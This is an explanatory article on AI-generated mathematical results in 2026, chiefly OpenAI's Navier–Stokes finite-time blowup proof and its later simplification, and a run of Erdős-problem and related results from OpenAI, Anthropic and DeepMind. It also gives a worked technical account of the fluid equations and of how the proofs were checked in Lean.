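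Whether OpenAI's result counts as a solution depends partly on how the word is defined. Most people would call a yes-or-no question solved once there is a correct proof, and De Toffoli and Duede accept that the formalisation makes this one certain. Their distinction is still useful because it identifies what was missing in September. It also allows for improvement, because a proof's intelligibility depends on who reads it and how much work they have put in, so a proof that nobody understood in September might make sense to specialists by November.

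De Toffoli and Duede also argue that mathematics was never only about solving problems. Mathematicians invent concepts, find new questions, connect separate areas and teach, and an AI system that wrote perfectly clear proofs would leave much of that work undone. De Toffoli and Duede therefore see no need to fall back on the comparison some people have made with chess and Go, whose players carried on after computers beat them because they enjoy the game. Clear proofs would still remove the main complaint about Navier–Stokes, so it matters a great deal how hard it is to turn an answer into an explanation.

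### Studying the proof afterwards

After a correct proof is announced, people can still work out what each part is for, remove what the argument doesn't need and explain the rest, and AI can help them. Baker (2026) reports in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that he has used AI to better understand ideas that interest him, which is supposedly the purpose of research. On this view, understanding now comes after the proof instead of before it, perhaps sooner than it would have otherwise. Navier–Stokes is a good test of this view because the proof is long and difficult, and the problem is so famous that many capable people had a reason to read it.

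Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians had gained little understanding from the proof. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the 166-page manuscript did not explain which parts were important and which were routine. He expected it to help the field only after serious rewriting.

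Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai had begun that rewriting by the end of the month. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) gives a "readable and accessible version" of the first half of the construction, a swirling flow that keeps roughly the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales. Lei and Ren kept the explicit calculations, explained how the pieces determine one another and added a simpler model of what happens at the core. This half alone takes about 180 pages, more than OpenAI's whole manuscript. *Part II* (2026) followed on 4 November and covers the other half, in which rapid oscillations cancel the error that the swirling flow leaves in the equations.

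On 27 November, eleven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the same two mathematicians published *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), which covers the whole argument in about 120 pages. They removed three stages of the original construction and changed how the oscillations work. In OpenAI's proof, each round of corrections leaves an error for the next round to reduce. After a starting step, Lei and Ren replace these rounds with an equation whose solution gives the correction directly. In the same way, one can find the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … without adding term by term, because the total x must satisfy x = ½ + x/2, which gives x = 1.

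Lei and Ren also supply much of what Gómez-Serrano had found missing. They name the two ideas from OpenAI's proof that their own relies on. One keeps a change in one part of the flow from disturbing the rest, and the other allows two families of oscillations to cancel the error between them. They also show that the force can be arbitrarily small, provided the fluid is already moving at the start. By the end of November, NPR's headline that humanity had learned nothing "so far" was no longer true.

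New questions also followed. By 29 September Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vlad Vicol had proved that certain flows of a similar shape cannot break down if the force is analytic, a stricter condition than the smoothness that OpenAI's proof requires. Their result helps show how far a construction like OpenAI's could go, the kind of question a fruitful problem is supposed to lead to. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a proof of blowup without any force. It uses a different kind of solution, and they had been working on such problems for most of a year, so it may owe little to OpenAI. Even so, the field kept producing major results after the problem was supposedly spoiled. It may take years to find out whether the ideas in OpenAI's proof will be useful for other equations.

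In another case, the explanation came much faster. In October, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found a three-dimensional shape whose copies fill space but never in a repeating pattern, the first single shape known to do this. Ioannis Tsiokos, who had prompted the model, shared a 61-page paper and said he followed the geometric intuition but not the mathematics. Stange and Harriss report that within days Chaim Goodman-Strauss had shortened the argument to eight pages, built around a diagram of matching arrows. A picture of the shape in the longer paper had given an important clue to the main idea.

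The right mathematicians can recover an explanation from an answer, but not everything Tao wanted. Lei and Ren worked from the finished proof, which omits the approaches that OpenAI's agents abandoned and their reasons for choosing this one. Anyone who wants to know why a more obvious method fails may have to try it again.

The work also takes time that few people have. At Lei and Ren's pace, the 722 papers in a single OpenAI release would take two people about 150 years. Most of those papers are surely easier, and AI may speed up the reading, but most also concern problems far less famous than Navier–Stokes. The old system also offers little reward for this work. In Part I, Lei and Ren state that they "claim no original mathematical contribution", though many of their colleagues must have been glad to have the paper.

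They were also unusually well prepared. Lei has published since at least 2011 on the type of flow in OpenAI's proof, including conditions under which such flows cannot break down. He learned this while the Navier–Stokes problem was still open. Fewer people will be able to explain the next proof if fewer students spend years on problems like it.

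## How quickly was AI solving open problems before September 2026?

Between May and August 2026, AI systems settled famous problems at intervals shorter than the eleven weeks Lei and Ren took to simplify one AI proof. On 20 May, OpenAI announced the disproof of a conjecture Erdős had made in 1946. On 19 July, a researcher at Anthropic disproved a conjecture from 1939, and on 1 August OpenAI released ten more results.

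Few people had expected this at the start of the year. In January Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as easy or medium questions in a school math contest. He added that the models couldn't do anything that takes a person six months.

### Contest questions and old papers

Litt was referring to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest where several AI models solved five of the six problems in July 2025. The organisers already knew the answers, so this added nothing to mathematics, but according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it persuaded sceptical mathematicians to try the models on their own research. Ernest Ryu of UCLA chose a question from 1983 about an algorithm for finding the lowest point of a function. ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs that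 contained useful steps, which he checked and fed back to it. He had a proof of a simpler version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and of the full result a few days later.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems, as quoted by the technology site Doocs. The model had actually found solutions that were already in the research literature. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to AIChief, and Weil withdrew it.

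Scientific American reported that by February 2026 AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding forgotten papers.

New solutions came more slowly, and at first from amateurs. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties, posted an AI solution to problem 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. By 4 January they had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it nobody knew the answer, so they pretended the problem was easier than it was.

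In the spring, GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196, a 60-year-old question about collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, had given the model only the problem's statement. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reported that experts thought the method might have further uses. Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates with public models were getting most of the new results, even though AI companies had more advanced models.

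### The unit-distance conjecture

The companies caught up on 20 May. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row with unit spacing have n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing has about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair includes two points.

A grid with different spacing does better. On a grid of whole-number points, most points have 12 others at a distance of exactly 5. Four of them lie along the same row or column, and the other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1, which gives about 6n pairs. A larger grid has room for longer distances that occur in more directions. Erdős used such distances to get n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent falls slowly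 towards 1 as n grows, because log log n grows too. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and for nearly 80 years most experts believed him.

The model disproved this by showing that the exponent does not have to approach 1. OpenAI (2026) announced that, for some fixed δ greater than zero, there are infinitely many n for which n points can have at least n^(1 + δ) unit pairs. The AI proof gave no value for δ, but on the same day Sawin (2026) showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that 0.014 is possible.

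| Arrangement | Pairs exactly one unit apart |
|---|---|
| Points in a row | n − 1 |
| Square grid with unit spacing | about 2n |
| Rescaled grid (Erdős, 1946) | n^(1 + C/log log n) |
| New construction, with Sawin's exponent (2026) | more than n^1.014, for infinitely many n |
| Upper limit for every arrangement (1984) | a constant times n^(4/3) |

The gain appears only when n is extremely large. If C is about 0.7, roughly what the best rescaled grids achieve, C/log log n stays above 0.014 until log log n reaches 50, when n has more than 10^21 digits. The gain still refutes the conjecture, which was about what happens as n grows without limit.

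The idea behind the construction came from number theory. The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 is not prime because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is exactly one unit from zero, again because of the 3-4-5 triangle. OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, called algebraic number fields, in which far more differences have length one. To prove that suitable fields exist, it used a theory of infinite towers of fields, which number theorists knew well but had never connected with distances in the plane.

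Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and Chen's colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Sellke and Sawhney had also done the previous autumn's literature searches. This time OpenAI brought in outside experts before announcing anything. Nine mathematicians, including Tim Gowers, Noga Alon, Melanie Matchett Wood, Bloom, Litt and Sawin, checked the argument and wrote a companion paper with a simplified version. Gowers said that if a person had submitted the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the field's most prestigious journal, he would have recommended it "without any hesitation".

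Gowers and his colleagues were impressed, but several of them pointed out that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much more valuable than a counterexample, since it would probably have needed entirely new insights. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians now understood the subject better, because number theory was evidently more useful in geometry than anyone had suspected.

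Later work supported Bloom. Within weeks he and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove another well-known conjecture of Erdős in the case of real numbers. It predicts that if you take all the sums and all the products of pairs of numbers from a set, at least one of the two collections must be very large. The case of whole numbers is still open. By August OpenAI could list five papers that built on the AI's disproof. The AI solution had given people new questions to work on, as Tao says good problems used to do.

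### The same problem at Anthropic

Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge gave the unit-distance problem to Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model. Several copies worked on the problem separately. One copy then summarised their approaches for further copies, which again worked independently. Sholto Douglas, an engineer at Anthropic, said Mythos had solved the problem with a "cute, simple proof" and saw this as a sign of "serious overhang", according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. He presumably meant that existing models could already solve many problems that nobody had yet given them.

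Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model. Litt, who had helped to check OpenAI's proof, called the Mythos result "a bit worse", though Mythos reportedly found OpenAI's solution as well. The Mythos result is probably weaker. Reservoir, an index of Lean software, includes a computer check of a one-page disproof by Alpöge. The disproof shows that for any constant C, some arrangements have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) unit pairs. This refutes the conjecture as Erdős wrote it in 1946, but the exponent could still fall to 1 more slowly than he thought, a possibility that OpenAI's proof rules out.

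Alpöge also had an advantage, because everyone knew by then that the conjecture was false. Most experts had believed it was true, so a system starting from scratch could easily have spent its effort trying to prove it. Even so, this was the first clear case of the two companies matching each other on one problem. From then on, when one company solved a problem, mathematicians had reason to think the other could solve it too.

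### July and August

Alpöge's next result, found with Claude Fable 5, was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials, such as x² + yz, to send each point to another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near a given point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first, so no two points can land in the same place. Alpöge's counterexample is a map of three-dimensional space whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place.

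A counterexample like this is easy to verify, and somebody had checked it in Lean by the next morning, but it is much harder to say where it came from. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said it would be nice "to be able to tell a story" about it. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, also interviewed Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean. Buzzard was delighted by the news but thought AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof. OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript appeared seven weeks later.

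OpenAI's release of 1 August covered ten problems in areas as different as quantum computing and sphere packing. An internal version of a model called Astra produced the arguments. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), all ten problems had been open for at least a decade, and OpenAI published 249 pages of proofs with Lean versions of every result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* is slightly more careful than that headline, saying that each result either settles a problem or makes "substantial progress" on it.

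One of the ten concerns sets of points in which every two points are joined by a line in one of k colours. The largest such set with no triangle of a single colour has five points when there are two colours and 16 when there are three. OpenAI's result shows that this maximum grows faster than exponentially as k increases, which settles problem 183 on Bloom's list. OpenAI's release also settled problem 146. Bloom regards both problems and the unit-distance conjecture as famous questions on which people had written numerous papers.

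OpenAI said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Its wording suggests a total for all ten, but Willison (2026) read it as the cost of each. He also noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them.

Anthropic had several results in August. Over a weekend, Alpöge, two colleagues and Claude found a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 table of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that they also filled all the remaining gaps in the known sizes up to 2,000.

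By the middle of the month the company had also announced progress related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis itself, but none of the 650 ideas it tried worked. Sumner told it to try again, and in the next day and a half about 60 Claude agents found the new bound by combining published work from several groups. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, but Alpöge and Claude proved it in November.

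In Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, Claude formalised an existing proof, a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's. In 2024, Buzzard had launched a community project to do this, which he expected to take years. Claude did it between 7 and 17 August, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, and the company published the result on 4 September.

The finished proof has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as the main library of formal mathematics it builds on, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. The work succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, moved it to a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others. Peng's only mathematical advice was occasional instructions about what to do first.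 To guard against proving the wrong statement, Anthropic also checked that Claude's theorem matched the version of Fermat's theorem in the standard library.

The formalisation therefore didn't solve an open problem, but it made it likely that open problems would be solved faster. Buzzard said that similar techniques would make it possible to check AI-generated mathematics rigorously, which had been "an extremely costly human-led process". The unit-distance disproof shows how much work this can save. The proof is 18 pages long, while a later Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep theorem that the original could cite.

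### Counting the solutions

Companies choose which results to announce, so their announcements are a poor guide to how quickly AI was solving problems. Bloom's website has a longer record. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, or between five and six a month. AI tools then helped with about 100 in the four months or so up to February 2026, around 25 a month. Both figures include problems that somebody had solved years earlier, so they partly measure how quickly people were correcting the list.

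They also don't show how many of these problems people would have solved without AI. Noga Alon has solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, but he has stopped trying. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. If AI solves a problem that Alon would otherwise have solved, AI's count goes up, but the total number of solved problems is the same as it would have been without AI.

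The importance of the solved problems matters even more. At the start of August the website listed 565 problems as solved. But Bloom, who chose the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, estimated that AI had so far solved only three to five problems of the same standard (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

A few research groups have also published how many problems their systems tried, which gives a success rate. The earliest of these trials used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes computer programs and gradually improves them.

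| Trial | Problems tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, spring 2025 | 67 from several areas | 23 small improvements on the best known result |
| DeepMind, published January 2026 | 700 Erdős conjectures | 4 new solutions and 9 forgotten ones |
| DeepMind, published May 2026 | 353 formal statements of Erdős problems | 9 resolved |
| Epoch AI, published September 2026 | 68 difficult Erdős problems | 2 solved by GPT-6 Astra, none by four other models |

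These rates are much lower than the announcements might suggest, and some of the successes did not resolve the whole problem. DeepMind's nine statements came from seven problems, because some problems had several parts or versions. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, the system clearly resolved four of the seven. Whether it resolved a fifth depends on the interpretation of the question, and the other two remain open. The trials also can't show a trend, because Epoch AI's problems were much harder than DeepMind's and its models had to write their solutions in Lean for no more than $300 each.

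In Epoch AI's extra attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. If OpenAI's $2,000 figure covers only successful attempts, the full cost of its August results could also be many times higher.

Epoch AI's other benchmark, Open Problems, covers more of mathematics. In August Epoch AI recorded a solution there by AI alone, the Hadamard matrix of order 668. That month it also credited people with solving a problem about a symmetry group called M23, although they had worked with AI and one of them had said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the machine's. The benchmark's first AI solution, in March, was to a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had failed to prove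 in 2019. Brian expected the solution to be publishable and fairly likely to lead to new questions, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. In July Epoch AI removed the problem from the list as not notable enough.

That decision may have been right, but it illustrates a difficulty Litt raised in January. People often judge how hard a problem was after seeing the solution, and a solution from a machine can make them lower their estimate. Bloom's 68 problems are less subject to this effect because he chose them before anyone had solved them.

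Solving three to five major Erdős problems between May and August is a little over one a month, and at that rate the 68 would have lasted about five years. According to Epoch AI (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by the end of October.

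## What was proved about the equations of fluid flow?

The official Navier–Stokes problem consists of four statements, and proving any one of them settles it. Between September and November 2026, two groups used AI to prove several results about fluids. Some of these results, including OpenAI's solution of the official problem, allow an external force, and others don't.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to every small parcel of a fluid. For a fluid of density 1 they are

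∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity, which varies from place to place and from moment to moment, and p is the pressure.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∂u/∂t | How quickly the velocity changes at a fixed point |
| (u·∇)u | How quickly a parcel's velocity changes because it moves to a place where the flow is different |
| −∇p | The push from high pressure towards low pressure |
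| ν∆u | Viscosity, which pulls each parcel's velocity towards that of its neighbours; ν measures its strength |
| f | Any external force, such as gravity or a propeller |

The first two terms add up to a parcel's acceleration. The second term accounts for why a leaf on a river speeds up where the river narrows, even if the current at each point stays the same. The equation ∇·u = 0 means the fluid is incompressible, so as much flows into any region as flows out of it.

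Most of the difficulty comes from (u·∇)u, because it multiplies the velocity by itself. Doubling every speed makes this term four times as large but only doubles the viscous term. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations.

A flow is smooth if its velocity and every rate of change of its velocity are finite and vary without jumps. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations have solutions for all time in a generalised sense, but he could not show that a smooth flow stays smooth. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University turned this question into four statements in the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem.

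| Statement | Where the fluid is | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth for ever |
| B | A periodic box | None | The same |
| C | Infinite space | Smooth | For some smooth starting flow and force, no smooth flow with bounded energy lasts for ever |
| D | A periodic box | Smooth | For some smooth starting flow and force, no smooth flow lasts for ever |

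In a periodic box, fluid that leaves through one face comes back through the opposite one. In infinite space, the starting flow and the force must also fade quickly at large distances. A and B are claims that the flow stays smooth, while C and D are claims that it can break down.

C allows a force and A doesn't, so they aren't exact opposites. Both would be true if a fluid left to itself always stayed smooth but one stirred in just the right way did not. A proof of C therefore solves the official problem without settling whether a fluid can lose its smoothness on its own.

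### Why bounded energy does not prevent blowup

A fluid's kinetic energy is E = ½∫|u|² dx, half the square of the speed added up over all of space. Without an external force, viscosity can only reduce it. Limited energy does not by itself limit the fluid's speed, because a very small region can move very fast without containing much energy.

Suppose that u and p solve the equations with no force. For any number λ greater than zero, define a smaller and faster copy of the flow by

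u_λ(x, t) = λ u(λx, λ²t) and p_λ(x, t) = λ² p(λx, λ²t).

A derivative in space brings out a factor of λ, and a derivative in time brings out λ². Each term of the equation for the copy is therefore the original term multiplied by

- λ · λ² = λ³ for ∂u/∂t
- λ · λ · λ = λ³ for (u·∇)u
- λ² · λ = λ³ for ∇p
- λ · λ² = λ³ for ν∆u.

All four factors are the same, so the terms still balance and the copy is also a solution. Its energy is

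½∫λ²|u(λx, λ²t)|² dx = λ² · λ⁻³ · E = E/λ,

where λ⁻³ appears because the copy is λ times smaller in each of three directions. With λ = 10, it moves ten times as fast in a region a tenth as wide, goes through the same motions in a hundredth of the time and has only a tenth of the energy.

If a flow turned into a half-size copy of itself, then a quarter-size copy, and so on, its speed would double at each stage while its energy halved. If the first stage lasted one second, the next would last a quarter of a second and the one after that a sixteenth, so infinitely many stages would be over in 1⅓ seconds. In two dimensions, however, a copy λ times smaller has energy λ² · λ⁻² · E = E, the same as the original, and mathematicians have long known that two-dimensional flows stay smooth.

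The calculation shows only that passing from one stage to the next is consistent with the energy, not that any real solution does so. In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, Tao (2014) altered the (u·∇)u term so that the equation kept its energy law and essentially all the standard estimates of the term's size, and then constructed solutions that blow up. A proof of smoothness that used only those facts would also apply to the altered equation, where smoothness fails, so a proof of A or B had to use some finer property of the real equations.

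### Why a force does not make the problem easy

With an external force, blowup may look trivial. You can choose any incompressible flow you like, including one that reaches infinite speed at time 1, and rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u.

But if the flow blows up, the terms on the right normally do too, and so does the force. Statements C and D require a force that stays smooth through the moment of blowup, so a force obtained this way usually doesn't qualify.

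A simpler equation, u′ = u² + f, shows how it can succeed. Here u is a single number that changes with time, u′ is its rate of change, and f is the force, which must equal u′ − u². All three choices of u in the table become infinite at t = 1.

| Chosen u | u′ | u² | Force needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/(1 − t) | 2/(1 − t)² | 4/(1 − t)² | −2/(1 − t)², which blows up |
| 1/(1 − t) | 1/(1 − t)² | 1/(1 − t)² | 0 |
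| 1/(1 − t) + (1 − t) | 1/(1 − t)² − 1 | 1/(1 − t)² + 2 + (1 − t)² | −3 − (1 − t)², which is smooth |

In the last two rows, the infinite parts of u′ and u² cancel. For a fluid, the cancellation has to work at every point in space, in all three components of the velocity, and for every derivative of the force. The flow must also be incompressible.

A bounded force cannot by itself push a fluid to infinite speed in a finite time, since the speed it adds is at most its maximum strength multiplied by the time. The rest of the speed has to come from the fluid's own motion. In Lei and Ren's simplified version of OpenAI's proof, the force even dies away towards the point where the speed becomes infinite, faster than any power of the distance to that point.

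### Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layers

"Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a likely singularity in the Euler equations for fluid in a cylinder. Hou and Jiajie Chen later proved that it occurs. But the cylinder's solid wall may cause the singularity. Without a boundary, Fefferman said, the cause would be the fluid itself.

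Most people in the field followed Hou in combining computer calculations with rigorous bounds on the errors. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University, developed a method without computers in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. They built a singularity out of infinitely many layers, each finer than the one before. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explained the strategy hours before OpenAI's announcement. It goes roughly like this:

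1. Start with a smooth flow, u_lo, and the force f_lo that it needs.
2. Add a much finer ripple, u_hi, which is tiny at first. The combined flow needs a slightly different force, f_lo + f_hi.
3. Choose the ripple so that the larger flow stretches and strengthens it. The ripple can then grow a great deal while f_hi stays very small.
4. Time the growth so that the ripple takes over shortly before the blowup. It now plays the part of the larger flow.
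5. Add a still finer ripple and repeat, leaving less time for each stage, so that infinitely many stages finish in a finite time.

The ripple can start so small because the amplification is exponential. Something that grows at a rate of 10 per second becomes about 22,000 times as large in one second. Tao (2026) pointed out in a shorter post that the fine layers have very little effect on the coarse ones, so adding a layer doesn't spoil the earlier ones.

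Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the method fell short because infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. Suppose one layer's force has ripples 1/100 of a unit wide and 1/1,000 of a unit high. Its slope is then about 1/10, and its second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends, is about 10. If the next layer's force has ripples 1/10,000 wide and 1/1,000,000 high, the slope falls to about 1/100 but the second derivative rises to about 100. As the layers continue this way, the total force and its slope stay finite, but its second derivative grows without limit. For the total force to be smooth, the heights would have to shrink faster than every power of the widths.

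Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's 2023 result for the Euler equations had roughly this defect. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* gives the regularity of their force as C^(1, ½−ε), for any small ε. The force therefore has a continuous first derivative, but that derivative may be too jagged to differentiate again.

In 2024 they did better with the porous media equation, which describes a fluid seeping through a material such as sand, by keeping every spatial derivative of the force bounded. Viscosity posed a different problem. The method depends on ever finer ripples, and viscosity makes a ripple ten times finer die out a hundred times faster. With Fan Zheng, they proved blowup for a "hypodissipative" version of Navier–Stokes, in which viscosity acts much more weakly on fine ripples, but the force was again rough.

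### What Alpöge and Buckmaster proved in September

On 7 September Alpöge and Buckmaster released proofs of blowup with a force smooth in both space and time for the porous media equation, the two-dimensional Boussinesq equations (which describe a fluid whose warmer parts rise) and the three-dimensional Euler equations. They had found a variant of the layered method that worked for all three.

*Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), a later paper on porous media, summarises the Euler theorem. The starting flow is smooth, occupies a bounded region, has rotational symmetry about an axis, and swirls around that axis. The force stays smooth through the moment of blowup.

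None of the three equations has the same kind of viscosity as Navier–Stokes, so these results did not prove C or D. Alpöge and Buckmaster also believed they had a proof for the hypodissipative equations, but they had not finished verifying it. Tao thought their method would very likely extend to Navier–Stokes and that completing the problem looked "very feasible". OpenAI announced its proof on 8 September.

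### What OpenAI's system proved

OpenAI released two theorems. According to the one on the Euler equations, which needs no force, some smooth starting velocity confined to a bounded region leads to a flow that stops being smooth after a finite time. The velocity's gradient, which measures how sharply the velocity changes from one point to the next, becomes unbounded, but the theorem doesn't establish that the speed does too.

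The proof avoids using a force by putting all the ripples into the starting velocity. They start so faint that infinitely many of them still add up to a smooth flow. The fluid then amplifies them one after another, with each ripple amplifying the next once it has grown.

The Navier–Stokes theorem does use a force. In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* it states that for every viscosity ν greater than zero there are a smooth force and a flow with these properties:

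- The fluid is at rest at time 0.
- The force acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time, and is smooth throughout, including at time 1.
- The flow is smooth at every time before 1 and never leaves a fixed bounded region.
- Its kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit.
- Its maximum speed is unbounded as time approaches 1.

This proves C because two smooth flows with bounded energy, the same start and the same force must agree for as long as both exist. Any other such solution would therefore have to match OpenAI's flow up to time 1, where the speed is unbounded. The flow stays in a bounded region, so it also fits inside a large enough periodic box, which proves D. The proof covers only ν = 1 in detail because multiplying all lengths and speeds by √ν gives a flow with viscosity ν.

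The flow is a vortex that contracts towards a point. Fluid spirals inward and leaves along the axis, upward on one side of a thin layer near the middle and downward on the other. It spins faster as it moves inward, like a skater pulling in her arms, although viscosity carries some of the spin back out.

Let τ be the time left before the blowup. The core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed positive number smaller than 1/100, while its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). Its energy is roughly the square of the speed times the volume:

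τ^(−1 − 2h) · τ^(3/2 − h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h).

This tends to zero. Each time τ falls to a hundredth of its value, the speed rises slightly more than tenfold and the core's energy falls to about a tenth, which is almost the rescaling with λ = 10.

The small number h, which makes the core longer and thinner as it shrinks, has a purpose. Rescaling leaves ∫|u|³ dx unchanged, because the factors λ³ and λ⁻³ cancel. Luis Escauriaza, Gregory Seregin and Vladimír Šverák had proved that an unforced flow stays smooth as long as this total stays bounded. In OpenAI's core it grows like

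τ^(−3/2 − 3h) · τ^(3/2 − h) = τ^(−4h).

If h were 0, the total would not grow. Even with h at nearly 1/100, τ has to shrink by a factor of more than 30 million before the total doubles. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's flow, because that flow has a force, but the theorem shows how little room there was for a blowup.

The core nearly satisfies the equations without an added force. The fluid far from the axis moves in circles, and only viscosity changes its speed, so it needs no force. But in the ring-shaped region between the two, the force needed to maintain the flow would become infinite.

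OpenAI's proof fills this region with brief, rapidly oscillating pulses. An extremely small external force starts each pulse, the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid makes it grow, and viscosity eventually damps it. The pulses' velocities average to zero around each ring, but the momentum they carry doesn't, because fluid moving outward with extra spin and fluid moving inward with too little spin both transfer spin outward. Two families of pulses together can move momentum both around the axis and along it, in the amounts needed to cancel the infinite part of the force. Further corrections remove what is left of it.

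Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quoted Sébastien Bubeck as saying that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by "totally different means" from Alpöge and Buckmaster, but described the Navier–Stokes proof as following a method similar to theirs. In the papers themselves, the Euler proof looks more like Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method than the Navier–Stokes proof does, since each ripple amplifies a finer one. OpenAI's Euler paper acknowledges the resemblance. The Navier–Stokes proof also uses a smooth force and amplified oscillations, but its blowup comes from a single contracting vortex, and the paper's survey of earlier work doesn't mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

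### What Lean checked

OpenAI's public collection of Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, covers C and D for every positive viscosity, as well as the unforced Euler theorem. Anyone can download the files and rerun the check, so readers don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

As with any Lean proof, people still have to check that the theorem is the one mathematicians wanted. For example, if the Lean version of C required the force to be smooth only before time 1, almost any flow that blew up at time 1 would satisfy it, and the proof would need no cancellation. The statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof, so experts can read them line by line.

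They also have to check the written proof separately, because a Lean proof can reach the same theorem by different steps. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's Lean proof does not follow the same steps as its written one. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose to translate it faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

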